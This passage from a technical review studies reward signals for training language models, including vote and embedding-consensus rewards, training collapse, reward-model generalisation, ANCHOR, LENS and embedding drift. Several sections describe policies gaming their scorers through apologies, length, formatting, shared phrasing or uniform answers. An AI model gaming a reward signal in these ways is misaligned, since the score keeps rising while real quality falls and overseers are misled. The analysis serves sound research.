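Training on fewer problems also helps prevent collapse. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Runs with 128 or fewer problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. With few problems, all the responses to each one soon agree, so the advantages become zero and the training signal ends. Latent-GRPO doesn't stop this way because GRPO magnifies any small differences left between embeddings, so it could keep pushing responses together after training with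 a vote would have stopped.

Another remedy is to take the votes from a frozen copy of the original model. The target answers then stay fixed, so the policy can't raise its reward by making its answers uniform. Shafayat and colleagues found this stable and about as accurate as voting with the current model. Freezing the model that computes the embeddings wouldn't give Latent-GRPO the same protection, because the centre would still move with the policy's responses. Developers would have to fix the centre, and the method would then score responses by their closeness to a reference answer.

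*Co-rewarding* (2025) instead uses votes on both the original question and a rephrased version. In tests on three Qwen models, performance declined sharply with ordinary majority voting but stayed stable with this method. A mistake that depends on the question's wording is less likely to win both votes, but a mistake the model makes under any wording would still win.

Zhang and colleagues don't report a collapse, but their runs were fairly short. In the experiments on the DAPO set, accuracy began to fall after 6,400 to 9,600 prompts. Latent-GRPO's main runs used 4,000 prompts on GSM8K, 6,000 on MATH and 9,000 on Open-Platypus. Settings such as the learning rate differed, so this comparison is only a rough guide. A longer run with accuracy measured throughout would be much more informative.

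### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

The early success of voting still needs explaining, because models improve even when trained on problems where their own majority answer is wrong. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, the majority answer was wrong on almost all of the 32 training problems, yet accuracy rose on competition problems outside the training set.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. GRPO computes a change to the model's weights for each prompt and adds up the changes across a batch. Part of the change from correct labels is similar across prompts, so that part accumulates. If the errors from wrong votes point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel. Suppose each prompt contributes 1 unit in the right direction and an error of 5 units in a random direction. Over 100 prompts, the useful part adds up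 to 100 and the error to only about 50. Over 2,500 prompts, they add up to 2,500 and about 250.

The researchers measured this on five models from the Qwen and Llama families. After they corrected for chance differences between batches, the change from majority votes and the change from correct labels had a cosine similarity of 1, within the margin of error. Each prompt contributed less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that prompt, so a wrong vote on a problem barely affected the model's answers even to that problem.

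Reward errors that follow a shared pattern don't cancel out. When the researchers reversed about 20% of correct rewards at random, the direction of the update stayed the same. When they reversed the same share by a rule that favoured short responses, the update's cosine similarity to the correct direction fell to 0.29. With 31% reversed this way, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

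This distinction may be a problem for Latent-GRPO. A majority vote goes wrong only on prompts where the most common answer is wrong. A score based on distance from the centre also ranks responses that give the same answer, and it may give higher scores to the same traits on every prompt, such as a typical length or a familiar closing sentence, so those errors would accumulate. Nobody seems to have measured this for embedding rewards, but Wilson and colleagues' method could be used to compare the updates from Latent-GRPO's rewards with those from correct labels on the same responses.

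Despite this cancellation, votes don't work as well as labels over a whole training run. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of reward, then took a majority vote over 64 samples for each MATH-500 problem. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting rewards and to 84.5% with correct labels. The errors from successive steps weren't fully independent, and they built up slightly faster than random errors would. The runs were much shorter than those in which other researchers saw a collapse, so the theory explains why voting works at first but doesn't rule out later failure.

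They also found that votes from a frozen copy of the original model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model but produced far less of the useful update. Frozen votes may therefore be safer but less effective for training, although Shafayat and colleagues saw little loss of accuracy from using them.

### Why open-ended writing is the hard case

Agreement rewards would be most useful for writing, because no program can check whether a speech or an essay is good. He and colleagues note that voting is hard to apply to many general tasks because there is no clear way to decide whether two responses match. Embeddings avoid this problem because they can measure the similarity of any two texts. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test Latent-GRPO on open-ended writing, where its main assumption is much less plausible.

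A maths problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so agreement is some evidence of correctness, but a request for a wedding toast has many good answers. Suppose the policy writes eight equally good toasts, five funny ones with embeddings at 0 degrees and three sentimental ones at 90 degrees. The plain average of the embeddings is at 31 degrees. After one update, the centre is less than a tenth of a degree from the funny toasts, and it later settles within 4 degrees of them. As in a majority vote, the funny toasts get a reward of 1 and the sentimental ones get 0, which gives advantages of 0.77 and −1.29. Training then makes funny toasts more common, so the next group will probably have an even larger majority of them.

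A model's responses often share the same weaknesses. If seven toasts open with the same stale joke and one opens with a good story about the couple, the toast with the story is the outlier and gets the lowest reward. Using the last token's embedding makes this worse, because toasts tend to end in similar ways and the embedding may mostly reflect the closing line.

Distance from the centre could still help catch broken responses. A toast that switches language halfway through or drifts into a recipe probably lies far from the others, and it deserves a low score. A developer could use distance to discard such responses, then rank the rest with a scorer trained on people's preferences. The filter would need a fixed cut-off, because removing the furthest response from every group would also remove some good but unusual toasts.

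## How well latent judgements generalise

Developers usually test a scorer on preference pairs much like the ones they built it from. Once the scorer is in use, the responses can differ from those pairs in four ways:

- The wording changes but the content doesn't, as in a paraphrase or a translation.
- The subject changes, for example from everyday conversation to mathematics.
- The people change, or the criteria they apply.
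- The policy changes, because developers train it on the scores and it starts to write responses it rarely wrote before.

Training is a harder test of the scorer than new wording, subjects or people. Those changes occur regardless of the scorer's weaknesses, while training steers the policy towards whatever the scorer overrates.

### Rewording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues tested generalisation to new wording and new subjects together. They compared reward heads, which score a response from its hidden state, with implicit reward models, which score it from the probabilities of its tokens. Both kinds started from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and learned from the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers trained every combination three times with different random seeds.

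Some of the models learned from 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which are mostly general conversation. Others learned from 1,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions in RewardMATH, a maths dataset. GPT-4.1 rewrote the UltraFeedback test responses, changing the wording as much as possible, and also translated them into French and Spanish. The table shows average pairwise accuracy on test sets of 200 pairs each.

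| Test set | Head, trained on chat (%) | Implicit, trained on chat (%) | Head, trained on maths (%) | Implicit, trained on maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
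| RewardBench, maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the heads were more accurate than the implicit models on every version of UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues conclude that heads are more robust to rewording. They attribute the heads' lead on the original test set to this robustness too, since ordinary test responses also use different words from the training responses. But rewording did not reduce the heads' accuracy any less than the implicit models'. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both by about 6.5 points, so the heads' lead was no larger than on the original responses. Translation lowered the heads' accuracy by 9 to 11 points and the implicit models' by only about 3.

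Some of the loss may come from the paraphrases rather than the scorers. The researchers checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning. But GPT-4.1 may have tidied up clumsy responses, which could have removed the reason for the original label.

The maths results are better evidence that heads generalise to new wording. Razin and colleagues treat the maths part of RewardBench as similar to RewardMATH in content but different in form. Heads trained on RewardMATH ranked 98.8% of the RewardBench maths pairs correctly. Implicit models ranked 51.5% correctly, although their accuracy on RewardMATH itself was almost the same as that of the heads.

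### Why hidden states help with rewording

Recall that one training step on a preference pair changes a reward head's score for a new response in proportion to

h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

The tokens affect the score only through the hidden states. If a paraphrase has a hidden state close to the original's, its score changes by a similar amount, even if the two texts share no words.

An implicit reward model, by contrast, may not generalise to responses that mean nearly the same as those it was trained on. Suppose a prompt asks for agreement or disagreement, with "yes" as the chosen response and "no" as the rejected one. Suppose also that training changes only the model's output matrix, which turns a hidden state into one number per token. A training step raises the number for "yes" and lowers the number for "no", but doesn't change the numbers for "sure" and "never". The probabilities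 of "sure" and "never" may still change, because all the probabilities must add up to one, but they change by the same factor. The gap between their rewards therefore stays at zero, and the model can't rank them.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses, an implicit reward model gets exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of responses that never appeared in the training data, however long training continues. They also prove that a reward head trained on the same frozen hidden states eventually ranks a new pair correctly if the direction that separates the training pairs by the widest margin does. Whether the reward head generalises therefore depends on how the language model has arranged its hidden states.

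With longer responses, an implicit model can do worse than chance. Each token of a new response interacts with each token of the chosen response. The effect on the new response's reward is the inner product of the hidden states just before the two tokens, multiplied by a weight:

weight = m − p − q + o

Here m is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. p is the probability the model gives the new token at the old token's position, and q is the probability it gives the old token at the new token's position. o is the inner product of the two lists of next-token probabilities. If "yes" and "sure" each have a probability of 0.4 at both positions and the remaining probability is spread over many tokens, o is about 0.32. The weight is then 0.52 if the two tokens match and −0.48 if one is "yes" and the other is "sure". Rewarding "yes" therefore lowers the reward for "sure", because the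 two words are alternatives at the same place in the sentence. The signs reverse for a rejected response.

This effect was large in one small experiment. The researchers trained four language models on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with four agreeing responses as chosen and four disagreeing responses as rejected. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the heads were still 100% accurate, while the implicit models were about 2% accurate.

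The 2% result is probably partly due to the wording of the responses. The paraphrased agreeing responses began with "My response would be", and two of the original disagreeing responses began with "My judgement". An implicit model that had learned to penalise an opening "My" would rank the paraphrases in the wrong order. This fits the researchers' claim that implicit models rely on surface cues, but other paraphrases might have given a result closer to 50%.

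Razin and colleagues also tested and rejected two other explanations for the gap. One was that judging is harder for implicit models to learn because they must also generate text. But when the task was to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once, implicit models reached 99.3% accuracy without being able to produce a single correct route. The other was that implicit models do worse because they score every token instead of only the finished response. But heads that averaged the hidden states of all the response's tokens showed the same pattern as heads that used the last one. This result also suggests that the pooling rule matters less here than the choice between hidden states and token probabilities.

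### When the subject changes

The theory predicts that heads will lose their advantage on a new subject. The direction that separates good conversation from bad may have little to do with whether a proof is valid, so similar hidden states no longer help. Heads trained on chat scored 51.3% on RewardBench's maths pairs, and those trained on maths scored 48.7% on UltraFeedback, both about the same as guessing.

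This explains why implicit models catch up on new subjects, but not why they sometimes do better. Razin and colleagues leave that question to future work. Their results give some reason to doubt that the implicit models had learned anything general about quality. On RewardBench's maths pairs, the implicit models scored 73.7% after training on chat and 51.5% after training on maths. If the higher score reflected an ability to recognise correct maths, training on maths should not have removed that ability. The score may have come from a surface feature, such as length or phrasing, that happened to match the labels.

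The implicit models lead more consistently on code, by 8 points after training on chat and by 14 after training on maths. A working program and a faulty one can differ by only a few characters, which is enough to change some token probabilities sharply but may hardly move a vector that represents the whole program. The heads' scores fit this explanation. After training on chat, the typical gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair was 1.01 standard deviations on UltraFeedback but only 0.41 on code.

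These results apply most directly to trained reward models. The researchers trained the whole network in every experiment in the table, so the hidden states could adapt to the task, which frozen embeddings cannot do. The closest they came to testing a rule that compares frozen embeddings was on the agreement prompts, where they calculated the widest-margin direction from the hidden states of the original language models, before this training. That direction ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly with instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them with base models.

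That direction is a weighted sum of differences between labelled examples, so a prototype rule might also have done well. But telling agreement from disagreement is much easier than judging which of two helpful answers is better. Plain cosine similarity can fail even at the easier task. Blair and colleagues found encoders that placed an opinion closer to an opposing one than to a reworded version of itself.

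### New people and new criteria

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others in the same category, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The paper studies weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from the original labels and then labels new pairs for a larger model. This imitates a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the large ones 8 billion.

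Their method, ANCHOR, is meant to stop training on one dataset from erasing features that would be useful on others. It keeps a frozen copy of the large model and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × average squared change in the hidden states

The change is the difference between the last-layer hidden states of the model in training and those of the frozen copy, over the response's tokens. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) had already constrained hidden states to help reward models generalise.

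The next table averages the published accuracies over both model families and all six datasets. Each test set counts equally in both columns, so the columns are comparable.

| Reward model | Same dataset (%) | Other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 78.0 | 71.4 |
| Large model, ordinary training | 79.2 | 73.9 |
| Large model, ANCHOR | 80.4 | 74.8 |
| Large model, original labels | 80.2 | 75.0 |

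ANCHOR raised the reward models' accuracy by 1.1 points on the dataset used for training and by 0.9 on the others, but accuracy still dropped by more than 5 points when the dataset changed. Training on the original labels produced a similar drop, so weak labels aren't the main reason for it.

Individual results varied much more. When Llama trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised its accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 54.4% to 61.2%. ANCHOR lowered Qwen's accuracy on the same transfer from 59.4% to 56.8%. Both results are well below the roughly 73% that the models reached when they trained on Anthropic's data with ANCHOR.

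Some evidence suggests that ANCHOR keeps useful information in the hidden states. Le and colleagues froze Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3, then trained linear probes on their hidden states with the original HelpSteer3 labels. With ANCHOR, the probe's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 75.2% on HelpSteer3, from 55.1% to 60.0% on Anthropic's data, and from 69.3% to 70.3% on UltraFeedback. ANCHOR also helped the reward model trained on HelpSteer3 select the best of four UltraFeedback responses, raising its success rate from 45.2% to 48.9%.

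However, of the three values of λ the researchers tried, the smallest, which penalises changes to the hidden states least, gave the best results, and an even weaker penalty might have done better. Keeping the model's weights, rather than its hidden states, close to their original values also helped. After Llama trained on HelpSteer3, this alternative did better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback but worse on Anthropic's data.

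These experiments can't show how well a scorer adapts to new people, because the datasets differ in almost every respect. The average preferred response has 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Several people graded each HelpSteer3 pair, while each Anthropic label records a single human choice and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences.

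A clean test would keep the responses fixed and ask a different group of people to label them. Even then, lower accuracy wouldn't prove that the scorer had failed. Suppose it matches the original group's choice on 75% of pairs, and the new group agrees with the original group on 80%. If the two kinds of disagreement are unrelated, the scorer will match the new group on

0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65%

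of pairs. The missing 10 points come from disagreement between people. No change to the embeddings can remove them while the scorer gives everyone the same ranking. A scorer with separate prototypes or weights for different users could, but it would need some labels from the new group.

### Whether nearby embeddings keep the same ranking

Similarity rules assume that moving a short distance in the embedding space rarely changes a response's quality. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, rely on the same assumption to create extra training data. Their method, LENS, makes new preference pairs by altering embeddings, without writing any new text:

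1. A language model turns every chosen and rejected response into an embedding.
2. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, learns to represent each embedding with 16 numbers. An extra loss pushes the compressed versions of chosen and rejected responses apart.
3. LENS adds random noise to the compressed versions, keeps the most plausible results and converts them back into full embeddings.
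4. Each new embedding keeps the label of the response it came from. A small neural network then learns to score embeddings from the original and new pairs together.

Tao and colleagues prove that small enough changes preserve the ranking of a pair. In the simplest version, an ideal scorer changes by at most L points per unit of distance, and LENS moves each embedding by at most ε. The new score gap is then at least

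old gap − 2Lε

If L is 2 and ε is 0.1, the gap can shrink by at most 0.4, so a pair with a gap of 1 keeps its ranking, but a pair with a gap of 0.3 might not. The theorem assumes that the ideal scorer changes smoothly across the embedding space but doesn't prove that this holds for real responses. The negated medical advice described earlier is a likely exception.

The experiments started with 1,000 preference pairs from either HH-RLHF or TL;DR. The trained scorer then chose the best of 16 responses to each test prompt, and a separate Skywork reward model scored its choices. Without extra pairs, the average score was 1.43 on HH-RLHF and 0.78 on TL;DR. The table shows the scores after expanding the training data to two or eight times its original size.

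| Source of extra pairs | HH-RLHF, 2× | HH-RLHF, 8× | TL;DR, 2× | TL;DR, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly written responses | 1.51 | 1.73 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| Noise added to raw embeddings | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Samples from a bell-shaped distribution | 1.23 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| LENS | 1.86 | 2.20 | 1.25 | 1.48 |

LENS did better than adding newly written responses, and creating its data took 0.2 hours instead of 3.6. It also helped with all six language models tested. It looks like a promising way to get more use out of a small set of labels.

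The LENS results are weaker evidence about whether neighbouring embeddings deserve the same ranking. LENS doesn't rely on the original distances alone, because its second step uses the labels to separate good responses from bad ones. On HH-RLHF at four times the original size, the score peaked at 1.96 with a noise variance of 0.01, but it was still 1.51 with a variance of 1, which is as large as the spread the autoencoder aims for across its whole compressed space. If LENS still helps with that much noise, its benefit can't depend only on staying close to the original response.

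Adding noise to the raw embeddings is closer to what an untrained similarity rule assumes, and it made little difference. If small random changes had often reversed the true ranking, the extra pairs would probably have done more harm. But this is a weak test, because a random change in a space with thousands of dimensions is mostly in directions unrelated to quality. A stronger test would take real responses with very similar embeddings and count how often people judge one to be clearly better.

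### Comparing untrained rules with trained reward models

The reward heads, ANCHOR and LENS all involve training a scorer, so their results can't show how a bare similarity rule would compare with a trained reward model. Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and style, would allow a direct comparison. A useful test would start from one set of frozen embeddings and one set of labelled pairs, then compare the benchmark scores of a two-prototype rule, a trained linear head and a fully trained reward model. The difference between the rule and the head would show what learning the weights adds, and the difference between the head and the full model would show what changing the embeddings adds.

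Overall accuracy on such a benchmark could still mislead. Answer length alone predicts most of the labels in Mukherjee and Sitaram's version of RewardBench 2, so a prototype could score well there just by measuring length. The comparison would also need some pairs in which the better response is longer and some in which it is shorter.

### What training does to a scorer

Reward over-optimisation happens because a score is partly quality and partly error:

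score = quality + error

Selecting responses with high scores selects for both quality and error. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better in quality, and the other point is error. Best-of-N selection with a larger N finds responses with higher scores, but on average half of each gain is still error.

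Training can cause larger errors than this because it changes which responses the policy writes. If the scorer overrates apologies, the policy can learn to apologise more than any response in the original data did. The scorer's error then grows larger than any measured on its test set, and the score can keep rising while quality falls. Huang and colleagues use constant apologies as their example, and also list length, formatting, emojis and favourite phrases among the patterns that policies exploit.

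How a policy can exploit an embedding-based scorer depends on the scoring rule. A preference direction scores a response by how far its embedding lies along one line, so changes at right angles to that line do not affect the score. If the line captures politeness but not accuracy, the policy can become less accurate without lowering its score. The score may also reward exaggeration, because an embedding can lie further along the line than that of any good example.

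Cosine similarity to a prototype can't exceed 1, so a policy gains nothing by going beyond the prototype. But it can still raise its score by copying whatever the liked examples have in common, such as their length or opening phrases. GRPO doesn't slow down as scores approach 1, because it magnifies the small differences that remain. Similarity to other samples is even easier to exploit, because a policy can raise it by giving the same answer every time.

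Even without deliberate exploitation, scores become less informative as training continues. Huang and colleagues observed that a policy's responses to the same prompt become more alike late in training and that reward models give them nearly identical scores. R2M adds a loss term that pushes those scores apart. This helps if the reward model still ranks the responses correctly, but it would make an incorrect ranking more influential.

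### Frozen and live embeddings

When the embeddings come from the policy itself, training can change a response's score even if the text stays the same. Training adjusts the policy's weights to change its token probabilities, and those weights also produce the hidden states used as embeddings.

Suppose a prototype at (1, 0) was built with the original policy. Response A has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and response B has (0.6, −0.8), so A scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. If training then rotates the policy's embeddings by 30 degrees anticlockwise, A's similarity to the stored prototype falls to 0.39 and B's rises to 0.92, so the ranking reverses even though neither response has changed.

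Recomputing the prototype with the current policy would solve this problem, because rotating every vector together leaves the cosines unchanged. Consensus methods do this automatically, since they compute the whole group's embeddings at the same time. But training can also stretch or compress the space. If it shrinks the directions that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, recomputing the prototype won't restore the distinction.

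As with REFINE, GRPO produces such changes only as side effects. The risk is greater when a loss acts directly on the hidden states, as in Hidden-Align, because the policy can then reduce the loss by moving its embeddings together without writing better responses.

A frozen copy of the original model gives the same text the same embedding throughout training, so the policy can raise its score only by changing what it writes. The frozen copy still has fixed blind spots, which the policy can learn to exploit. It also has to process each response separately, but this may add little computation because many training methods already run a frozen copy to measure how far the policy has moved from the original model.

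*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) compared the two options directly. Its system, MeRLa, adds a small learned correction to an ordinary reward model's score. A network with fewer than a million parameters computes the correction from the prompt's embedding, the response's embedding, and the difference between the two. The network learns from preference pairs before the policy's training begins and then stays fixed.

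| Source of embeddings | Variance of the correction over 1,000 steps | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 0.002 | 90.8 |
| Live policy | 0.087 | 87.1 |

The direction of this result makes sense, but the numbers are hard to trust. Chu reports a win rate of 61.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before this training. Huang and colleagues got 34.5% with the same model and benchmark, even after training with R2M. Chu's comparison may be fair if both versions used the same set-up, but the unexplained difference from Huang and colleagues' figure makes it weak support for a gap of 3.7 points. The variances are also unclear. A frozen copy should give identical corrections for identical text, so a variance above zero suggests that the responses changed during the measurement too.

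The comparison also puts live embeddings at a disadvantage, because MeRLa's network was trained on the original model's embeddings and never adapted to the new ones, much like the stored prototype in the rotation example. By Chu's figures, the live version still did better than GRPO without the correction, which reached 84.3%.

R2M also uses the policy's live hidden states, and they improved its results, but it retrains the module that reads them after every policy update. The two findings are compatible if live embeddings help only a scorer that is retrained as the policy changes. Separating the effects would require testing both frozen and live embeddings with a fixed scorer and with a retrained one.

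A developer using live embeddings can check for drift with little extra work by setting aside a few hundred labelled pairs before training and rescoring them at regular intervals. The texts stay the same, so any change in their ranking must come from the embeddings or the scorer. If pairwise accuracy on this set falls, the scores have become less reliable, even if the policy's average reward is still rising. The check won't catch new kinds of bad response that the policy learns to write. Detecting those requires fresh labels on the policy's current responses.
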